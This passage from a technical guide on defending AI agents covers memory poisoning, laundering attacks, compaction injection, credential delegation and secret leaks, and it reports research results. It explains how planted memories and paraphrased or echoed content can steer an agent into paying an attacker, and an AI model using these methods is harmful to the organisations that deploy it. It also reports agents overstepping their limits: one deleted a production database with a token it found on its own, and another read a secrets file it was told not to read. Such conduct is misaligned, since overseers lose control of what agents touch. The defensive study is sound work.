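An agent can also lose a date when it saves information to memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier document with a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date and in July sends a payment to an obsolete account. The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and then caused the intended harm in 50.3%.

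### How often rewriting raises trust

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a memory system makes a claim look more authoritative than its source. The study uses 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user states a fact in one conversation, and in the other the same fact comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. A later task depends on the fact, and the agent should act on the fact only if the user stated it.

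The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from the weaker sources gained authority they shouldn't have had. The remaining combination saved none of those claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and gave too much authority to 17.8%. They therefore gave too much authority to about two-thirds of the claims they kept.

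Zhan and colleagues then gave models a stored fact directly and varied what came with it.

| What the agent received | Acted when the user had not authorised it | Acted when the user had |
|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The fact, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The fact, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The fact, with the most restrictive label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
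| The fact, with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

Without a source, the models could not tell the two cases apart and acted equally often in both. The warning made them more reluctant in general but no better at telling the difference. Under the most restrictive label, the user's own statements lost their authority when the same conversation contained a tool result, which is the opposite of the problem in the Norland example. Only the correct label let the models act on the right facts.

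Software can often work out the correct label. In a complete test, one model identified the message each stored memory came from, and a fixed rule assigned a label based on the speaker's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and task completion barely changed. But the labelling model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to mislead it.

### Recording what each entry came from

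The host can instead record what was in the context when the agent wrote each entry. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) builds a defence on this record. The writer of each entry signs it, and the host adds it to a log that doesn't allow silent deletions. Each entry also lists its parents, meaning the earlier entries that the agent had in its context, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much each parent influenced the new entry.

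Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is less safe. A new entry c takes the highest number among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The false email has trust 3, so the note based on it and the merged profile also get 3. A month later, the host refuses the payment because the account number comes from an entry derived from an external source. The host could instead replace the number with one from a trusted record and pay Norland's genuine invoice correctly.

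The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. This never misses a recorded parent, but it marks too much as untrusted. For example, a note about a clerk's holiday becomes untrusted if the agent had an outsider's email in view when it wrote the note. A second model can estimate each parent's influence instead, but after repeated rewriting the host may then stop marking text from an untrusted source as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou considered a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fourth weight is 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.31 and the fifth is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the host still marks the fourth rewrite as untrusted, but not the fifth.

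An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. If an attacker can get the scoring model to score the email's influence below the threshold, the resulting note will be trusted. The company can instead treat such entries as untrusted by default, but it will then block more legitimate payments.

The main test used a scripted agent and three kinds of memory attack. Signatures alone stopped only the attack by a writer without a registered key, while MemLineage stopped all three. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how real models behave. In a small test with live models, an undefended agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials on GPT-5.3-Codex and 2 of 10 on GPT-5.4 mini. With MemLineage, neither model's attempts succeeded.

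### Binding authority to origin

Lineage fails if the attacker can break the recorded link. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it:

- **Summarising.** The agent rewrites the email in its own words, and the link to the email disappears.
- **Echoing through a trusted tool.** The agent saves the account number in a ledger comment. A later search of the ledger returns the number as ledger data.
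- **Faking agreement.** The attacker sends the same claim from several addresses, so that the emails seem to confirm each other.

Louck's aim is a defence in which none of these can raise a record's authority. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to a record x, and let L be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is "non-malleable" if

D(L(x)) ≤ D(x)

for every record and every such sequence. To achieve this, the host sets a record's authority when it saves the record, according to the channel the data came through. Messages from the user and results from approved tools can justify an action, while content from outsiders can't. As in information-flow control, anything derived from several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one, even if a trusted tool returns it.

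Bank details sometimes change for legitimate reasons, so the host accepts a new account number if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company register and the bank. Otherwise the user can approve the payment with a single-use permission tied to the exact tool, account and amount. Ten emails from ten outside addresses don't count as confirmation, because outsiders aren't trusted sources.

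Louck checked the rules with a program that explores every possible state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, no outside record caused an action without confirmation. For defences that rely on a record's wording or on a breakable link, the program found an attack in which the record is saved, paraphrased and then acted on. A further machine-checked argument shows that no single step breaks the rule. Extending the result to any number of records and sessions still relies partly on reasoning by hand.

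Louck's design is closer to MemLineage than these results suggest. Its host also has to track what the agent read before writing a summary, which is a form of lineage. The main differences are that in Louck's design no score can remove the link between a summary and what the agent read, and the rules define how a record can gain authority.

In tests on eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time against both an undefended agent and a defence that scored content, and 47% of the time against a version of lineage tracking that Louck wrote for comparison. None succeeded against Louck's own design, which approved every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. The design also stopped four published memory attacks in all 1,152 runs, while those attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent.

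These guarantees depend on the host labelling each channel correctly and on the trusted sources being independent. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Two sources run by the same vendor should therefore count as one, and a large payment might need three independent ones.

### Receipts for remembered actions

Some false memories are about what the agent itself has done. Suppose a company requires a phone call to confirm any new account before the first payment to it. An attacker who can write to the agent's notes adds "I have already confirmed Norland's new account by phone." The agent reads the note, concludes that the call has taken place, and doesn't make it.

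Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, keep a separate log of the safety checks that the software has actually carried out. When a check runs, the trusted code that performed it adds a receipt:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is what the action concerned and sᵢ is its place in the sequence. HMAC_k is a message authentication code made with a secret key k, which the model never sees. Including the previous code mᵢ₋₁ links the receipts in a chain. If the agent proposes to skip a check, the host verifies the chain and looks for a matching receipt. If the host finds no match, it runs the check.

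Rahman and Kim tested this on three fairly old models, in scenarios involving medical records, question answering and purchases. They reworded false notes to avoid SENTINEL, a published filter that searches for suspicious phrases. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at least 98% of these attacks succeeded, with or without SENTINEL. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 44% succeeded, perhaps because the model often failed to infer what the notes implied. Signing the notes didn't help because the attacker used a plugin with permission to write them. With receipts, none of 300 attacks on each model succeeded, and the agent could still avoid repeating checks that had really taken place.

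The log protects only the decisions that the company connects to it. Its receipts also don't expire, so a call about Norland's old account could justify skipping the call about the new one. The company should include the account number and an expiry date in each receipt. Quick checks, such as looking up an account in the supplier register, are simpler to run every time. Receipts are more useful for slow checks like phone calls.

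### When a summary replaces the conversation

When the conversation in a single long task approaches the model's length limit, the host has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can interfere with defences that base an agent's permissions on the user's request.

In Progent, one of these defences, a model reads the latest user message before the agent acts and writes a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary software then enforces. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the host inserted the summary as a user message. If Progent reads that message, it treats any text the summary took from emails and documents as the user's own words.

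In one test, the user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, planted by an attacker, gives a different account number. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions based on the user's own messages never allowed it. Progent's own integrations avoid this problem by writing the permissions only once per session. But the agent then completed the second task in a session in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 when the researchers had Progent write new permissions for each request.

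Better summaries wouldn't fully solve the problem. Two recent models flagged an injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged a false account number written as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any system that sees only the text. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

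p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where TV measures how far the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of false ones. The only way past this limit is information from outside the text, such as a record of who wrote it.

In their solution, the host attaches an authentication code to each user message when it arrives and keeps the messages word for word. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, but the model that writes the agent's permissions reads only the user's messages. The host also checks the order and number of messages, so an attacker can't replay an old request or hide a later "cancel that". If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

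In 40 test runs, 7 attacks succeeded without this protection, and none succeeded with it while the agent was working from the summary. Eight kinds of attack on the protection itself also failed. The checks take less than half a millisecond. OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026, so its reviewing model attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

The invoice agent would benefit less than a personal banking assistant, because the clerk's request doesn't name any accounts.

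### What the protection costs

A host that treats every outside fact as untrusted will also treat a supplier's real change of address as untrusted. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured this drawback on six models, using a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions. Across five runs, each model encountered 150 false items, along with legitimate details that arrived the same way. In one setup, the model could see each memory's source, but the software enforced no restrictions. In another, the software also blocked actions based on untrusted memories until the user confirmed them.

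| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user, with no attacker: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
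| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough to protect four models, but it had little effect on Llama. A company that relies on labels alone could lose its protection when it changes models.

Each run of Motwani's test had 105 requests with a known answer and 15 legitimate outside facts. Enforcement brought every model to 86% because the agent had to involve the user once for each fact, or for 14% of the requests. The host then stored the fact as the user's own statement. The number of confirmations therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. If two of the invoice agent's 400 daily payments went to new or changed accounts, the clerk would have two to confirm.

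Surprisingly, the careful models repeated more questions when labels were not enforced than when they were. Without enforcement, the memory system could merge the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject. The merged record became untrusted and later expired, so the agent asked the same question again. With enforcement, the host prevented this by keeping trusted and untrusted records apart.

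The false items had simple, fixed wording, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the weaker setups. The simulated user was also unusually helpful because it always knew the right answer. It still approved one in ten false requests, which explains Llama's remaining 5%. When it approved half of them, Llama's figure rose to 15%. A clerk who confirms a new account by checking the email it came from would provide no protection.

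### Removing a poisoned record and everything derived from it

If the company discovers that Norland never changed banks, deleting the false email won't remove the note, the profile or anything else the agent has based on them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites research on SkillJack, an attack that works through procedures an agent has learned from its records. In that research, 80.0% of the attacks kept working after the original records were gone.

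Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, only 56.1% of attempts removed the false content and kept all the legitimate memories. Searching for suspicious text also helps little. *memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries of five kinds. Scores range from 0 to 1, and both doing nothing and wiping the whole memory score 0. Content detectors scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact contains no suspicious text to detect. Using records of where each entry came from worked best.

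Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose withdrawing everything affected before trying to fix any of it. For the false email, the process would go like this:

1. The host follows the recorded links from the email to the note, the profile and every later summary or procedure.
2. It takes all of them out of use at once, so that the agent can't pay 7302 while the repair is under way.
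3. It rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, such as the supplier register and the earlier history.
4. It checks each rebuilt record, and the records it depends on, before the agent can use them again.

The host should mark the old records as withdrawn instead of erasing them, because erasing an entry would break the hash chain and destroy evidence.

When a source changed, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records available. Zhao and colleagues' method left none, but any method that withdrew every record linked to the source would do the same if the links were complete. Rebuilding the records is harder. On one set of tasks, the method restored 45.1% of the records it tried to repair after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. It restored over 90% as many as an exhaustive repair did, at roughly 60% of the cost, but most of the withdrawn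 records stayed out of use.

Only some derived records need rebuilding after a fact is corrected. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) distinguishes records whose content changes with the corrected fact from those that merely descend from it. A summary of how much the company spent with Norland last year is the same whichever account is correct, but the supplier profile depends on the account. The host could restore the spending summary after a quick check and concentrate on the profile.

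This approach depends on the links between memories and their sources. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that the system can't repair a memory if nobody recorded its origin. Motwani found that when the host withdrew every document containing a false item, agents that kept no record of sources retained 67% to 93% of the saved false items, while agents that kept one retained none. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories the agents also lost.

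Work in progress also needs repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that repeated a wrong answer even after the researchers had deleted all the false memories behind it. It gave the right answer only when they reran the steps that had used those memories. The invoice agent should likewise recalculate any queued payment to Norland, and the company should finish the repair before it issues the agent new credentials. No memory system can recover payments already sent to 7302, so the company has to find them in the bank's records and ask the bank to recall them.

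## Giving an agent its own identity and narrow authority

When every check on an agent's context fails, the damage depends on what its credentials allow. The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's password or an API key that other programs already use. If the invoice agent used the clerk's bank login, the bank's records would show the clerk making 400 payments a day, and nobody could tell which ones the clerk had made personally.

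NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes such sharing as common in early agent projects. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

### An identity issued on evidence

A separate password for the agent would still have to sit in a file that someone could copy. Workload identity avoids this by issuing an identity to a running program on evidence of what it is and where it runs. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose the invoice agent's host runs on a server rented from Amazon. Based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, it would get its identity like this:

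1. An administrator registers an identity, such as `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`, on a central SPIRE server. The entry lists the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as the machine, user account and file path it runs from.
2. A helper program on the rented machine gets an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server asks Amazon whether the document is genuine and, if so, gives the helper its own certificate. This step is called node attestation.
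3. The invoice agent's host starts up and asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up that process's user account and file path. This is workload attestation.
4. If these facts match the registered conditions, the helper gives the host a certificate that contains the identity and carries the SPIRE server's signature.
5. The certificate lasts only a short time. The helper keeps replacing it, and according to *Workload identity in a hurry* (2026), the program that uses the certificate never has to manage renewal.

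The agent's configuration doesn't need to contain a password, so a thief who copies it won't find one. But the evidence covers only the machine and the process. If an email has hijacked the model, the host still receives the same certificate because it runs from the same file under the same account. The helper also couldn't distinguish between two AI agents that share one process, so a company that wants to tell them apart has to run them in separate processes.

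SPIRE also needs its own servers. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production. It considers SPIRE the stronger choice for fixed infrastructure, but too slow and heavy for sub-agents that exist for a single task.

### A token for the clerk and the agent

The certificate identifies the calling program to the bank, but not the person who asked it to pay. OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, can add that person's identity. The host sends the company's authorisation server a subject token, which represents the clerk, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also specifies where it will use the new token and what permissions it needs. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token that identifies the clerk and the agent.

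*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this delegation. In impersonation, by contrast, the new token identifies only the clerk, so the bank can't tell that an agent is acting. The standard permits both and leaves the choice to the server, so a company that wants separate records must configure delegation. The server should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

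A token for the morning's invoices might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finance clerk | Payments that nobody can trace to a person |
| Actor | The invoice agent | The agent's payments passing for the clerk's own |
| Audience | The bank's payment service | Use of the token at the mail server or ledger |
| Permitted action | Pay from the main account | Reading statements, or paying from the payroll account |
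| Limit | Approved suppliers only, £5,000 per payment, £100,000 in total | Payments to strangers and very large losses |
| Expiry | 10:00, an hour after issue | Use of an old copy |
| Key | Digest of the agent's public key | Use by someone without the private key |

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, also requires the issuer's name, the time of issue, a signature and a unique identifier. The identifier lets a service notice when someone presents the same token twice, which matters if the token is meant for a single use.

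### How the restrictions work

The audience field protects against a dishonest or compromised service. When the host calls an outside ledger tool, it has to send a token, and the tool's operator could forward that token to the bank. If the token's audience is "ledger", a bank that checks the field will refuse it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires services to reject tokens with a missing or incorrect audience, and recommends that they raise an alert.

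A token with several audiences is risky because every permission applies at every service. Suppose the agent needs to read email and write to the ledger. A single token for both services would also let it write email and read the ledger. Two separate tokens would grant only the access it needs.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program request narrower permission than a general right to make payments. For example, the host could request permission to pay £4,180 to Norland's registered account against one purchase order. These limits only work if the bank's software interprets and enforces them.

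Mutual TLS is one of two common ways to tie a token to its rightful sender. When the agent's host opens an encrypted connection to the bank, it presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a digest of that certificate, and the bank checks that the two match. The host can use a SPIFFE certificate for this.

The other way, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), doesn't need a client certificate. With each request, the host signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The bank verifies the signature using the public key tied to the token. But the statement doesn't cover the contents of the request, so it doesn't protect the account number.

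Both protections fail if the thief has the key as well as the token. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this by attacking their own system with a stolen token and the victim's workload identity.

### Delegation that can only narrow

The invoice agent might give a sub-agent the job of reading scanned invoices. If it passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also make payments. A safer rule is that a child token's scope S must lie within its parent's, and that its expiry time t can't be later:

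S_child ⊆ S_parent and t_child ≤ t_parent

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole chain. An agent's authority is limited to the unexpired permissions held at every step (C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ).

| Holder | Permissions | Limit per payment | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance clerk | Read invoices, read payroll, pay | £20,000 | 17:00 |
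| Invoice agent | Read invoices, pay | £5,000 | 10:00 |
| Scanning sub-agent | Read invoices | No payments | 09:15 |

If an attacker hijacks the sub-agent and adds "read payroll" to its list, the intersection still contains only "read invoices", because the invoice agent never had access to payroll.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee any of this. Jones and colleagues say that the old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the standard creates no firm link between them. An authorisation server could give the sub-agent a token that lasts until 11:00, an hour after the invoice agent's token expires. Revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one either.

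The standard also lets a token list earlier actors in the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking that list across several exchanges. The paper proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it cryptographically.

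### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds the narrowing into the token. The token is a series of signed blocks, and each agent that delegates work adds one. In Prakash's example, a person asks an orchestrating agent to research climate policy:

1. The person's system signs the first block. It allows searching and sending email, sets a budget of $5.00, permits at most three delegations and expires in 30 minutes.
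2. The orchestrating agent passes the search to a research agent. It adds a block that allows only searching, lowers the budget to $1.00 and gives the reason for the delegation.
3. The research agent sends the whole token to a search server. The server fetches the person's public key, checks both signatures and confirms that both blocks allow searching.
4. When the work is done, the research agent can add a block with a digest of the result and the cost.

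If the research agent tried to send an email, the server would refuse, because the second block doesn't allow it. Unlike token exchange, AIP lets the orchestrating agent narrow the token without contacting an authorisation server. AIP uses public-key signatures, so a server can check tokens without being able to forge them. With macaroons, an earlier design for tokens whose authority can only be narrowed, the server needs the secret that created the token to check it, so it could forge others.

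Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP stopped all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two were exceeding the allowed number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. Both break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens lack, so the test design favours AIP. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of a task that lasted about 2.75 seconds, most of which was spent waiting for two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prakash ran these tests on one machine, without real users.

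The budget is only a ceiling stated in the token, and the server doesn't add up what the agent has spent. With a £5,000 ceiling, the invoice agent could make ten payments of £4,180, or £41,800 in total, without breaking any rule the token enforces. Prakash leaves running totals to the software that runs the agents. The reason given for a delegation can be any non-empty text, so a hijacked agent could write a false one. A thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires, unless another safeguard prevents this, and the first version has no working revocation system.

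### Gaps in frameworks and standards

Dantuluri and Sundi hold that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority it was given, even if an attacker fully controls its model. They derive eight requirements from this standard, and LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default. The authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) meet some, because they call for short-lived tokens that work at only one server, but they don't require an agent to narrow its authority when it delegates to another agent.

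The researchers also rated existing standards. The table shows four of the eight requirements. Biscuit is the token format that AIP builds on.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Narrows at each step | Ties token to sender | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual TLS or DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
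| MCP authorisation | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

No standard meets every requirement, and the researchers found no agreed way to combine the standards for agents that delegate to each other. The ratings are judgements and are not always consistent. For example, the paper rates MCP as having partial support for rotation and revocation but none for audit records in one comparison, and the reverse in another.

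To show that a combination is possible, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a small authorisation service in about 160 lines of Python. They tested it without a live model, in 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed one. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment, so the ratio means little. More usefully, the narrowed token's reach depended only on the sub-agent's task, and would stay the same if the company added more tools.

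Many MCP servers lack even basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw.

The standards for agents are also at an early stage, although token exchange, mutual TLS for OAuth and DPoP are finished IETF standards. The MCP rules that Dantuluri and Sundi examined date from 28 July 2026 and build on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft at the end of August. Prasad and colleagues' proposal is an early draft from June. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, would standardise how different kinds of token identify the acting agent, but the version cited here was due to expire on 1 November. Prakash reports that the authorisation section of a third draft, published in early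 2026, read "TODO Security".

### The Drift theft

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to take data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. The tokens gave Drift access to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Each customer's Salesforce data therefore depended on Salesloft's security. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that most customers had probably never considered this dependence.

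According to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 to 18 August. The queries covered customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and one could return up to 10,000 cases. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. If anyone had pasted a password into a support case, a Salesforce token could help the attacker get into another system. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

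The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email feature, and on 9 August used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to open other mailboxes at the same companies. The Salesforce tokens did far more damage because they let the attacker read a company's records in bulk.

The attacker didn't need to manipulate the chat agent's context, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. Sender-constrained tokens might have helped, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the attacker couldn't use them. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss in either case.

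### A shared key and a narrow token compared

Suppose the invoice agent's company has 300 approved suppliers and five bank accounts holding £2 million between them. The bank's interface offers 12 operations on each account, including reading statements, making payments and changing who has access. A shared API key allows all 12 operations on all five accounts, or 60 in total.

The agent makes 50 payments an hour. If they average £1,200, it pays out £60,000 an hour, so a limit of £100,000 per hourly token leaves some room for busy periods. The company could go further and request a new token for each payment.

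| | Shared API key | Hourly token | Token for one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Who can receive money | Anyone | 300 approved suppliers | Norland |
| Most that can leave the company | £2,000,000 | £100,000 | £4,180 |
| Most that an unapproved account can receive | £2,000,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Works until | Someone revokes it | The hour ends | The payment goes through |

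The hourly token cuts the maximum loss to a twentieth, but the restriction on recipients matters more. A thief with the shared key could send the whole £2 million to an account abroad, while one with the hourly token could only overpay real suppliers, and the company could probably recover most of that money. These figures assume that the bank enforces the limits, keeps a running total and holds the list of approved suppliers where neither the agent nor the thief can change it.

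### NIST's position

NIST wants companies to adapt existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a concept paper, proposes a project to demonstrate how this would work. The standards it could use include SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP. The project would cover agents that a company runs itself and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It might also track where prompts and data come from, so that a company can consider this when deciding what an agent may do.

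The paper also includes open questions for readers to advise on, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still described the demonstration project as planned.

NIST takes a firmer position in a later blog post, arguing that companies can already use short-lived, narrow tokens and should stop giving agents permanent keys. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because of the same fatigue described in the CaMeL paper.

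Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft on tokens gives the most specific advice. It recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour and suggests considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications. The draft came out in December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. Its advice is voluntary unless a government policy or contract requires it.

### Identity and the right to act

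Several readers of NIST's blog post objected that knowing an agent's identity isn't enough to decide whether it should take a particular action. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that a system should carry out each consequential action only after establishing authority for it. Another reader wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

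Tallam adds that a series of permitted actions can produce a result that nobody authorised. Suppose the invoice agent may read supplier contracts and email suppliers. It could read Brightway Couriers' prices and email them to a competing courier without exceeding its permissions. Many authorisation systems would miss this because they check each request separately. Tallam proposes that they also check what the agent has already done in the session, so that reading a confidential contract could block a later email. Tallam has built the core of such a system but has not tested it with a live agent.

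The objection is correct, and NIST doesn't claim to have answered it. NIST asks in its concept paper how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. A token that permits only one specific payment comes closest to an answer, but the authorisation server has to decide 400 times a day whether to issue one. If it relies on the agent's claim that the company owes Norland £4,180, an attacker who can mislead the agent can also get the token.

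## Holding credentials outside the agent and authorising each high-risk action

Even a token that only allows a payment of £4,180 to Norland has to be stored somewhere, and someone or something has to decide that the payment is right. Developers often store secrets like this on the machine that runs the agent, in a file or in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). An agent that can run commands can usually read both.

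### How secrets leak through agents

The startup PocketOS lost its production database, with no attacker involved, after a coding agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Alger (2026) reports in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token to do so. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that the agent deleted the database and its volume-level backups with one API call, in nine seconds.

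Telling an agent not to read secrets isn't a reliable safeguard. A developer writing on eve.gd (2026) describes a colleague whose project instructions told Claude Code not to read the file of local secrets, but it read the file anyway. Once a secret is in the context, the host sends it to the model's provider and may save it in a transcript, so deleting the original file no longer removes every copy.

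A similar report appeared in November. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The report probably came from NordLayer, since TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer and its product AI Scout. AI Scout shows companies which AI tools and agents their staff use (Udinmwen, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*, 2026). NordLayer therefore profits from concern about such leaks, though the agent at PocketOS behaved similarly.

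The host can leak secrets too. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in a settings file, including any password in it. A security practitioner at ironPeak approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later found database passwords and API keys in a settings file that had gone into the project's history. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and chat transcripts.

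Developers also write keys into the instruction files that agents read at the start of a task. In two-thirds of the repositories where Radware's *The New .env* found a key in an agent file, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so checking only the usual documents would have missed it.

Sonar analysed malware that persists through coding-agent sessions and searches more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths for credentials. According to Docker, another piece of malware, s1ngularity, checked whether the victim's machine had a coding agent and used it to search for secrets. Sonar, Docker and Radware all sell security products, but a company can check its own files for exposed credentials.

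### What a credential broker does

A credential broker is a service outside the agent that holds credentials and makes approved calls on the agent's behalf. Some developers call it a credential proxy, the term used in Zorz's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). With a broker, Norland's payment would go like this:

1. The model outputs a payment call. The host sends it to the broker and proves its own identity, but has no bank credential to attach.
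2. The broker checks the call against the company's policy. It looks up Norland's account in the supplier register, finds the purchase order and adds the amount to the day's total.
3. If the payment passes, the broker takes the bank credential from its own protected storage and adds it to the request.
4. The broker sends the request to the bank's address, which comes from the broker's configuration and not from the agent.
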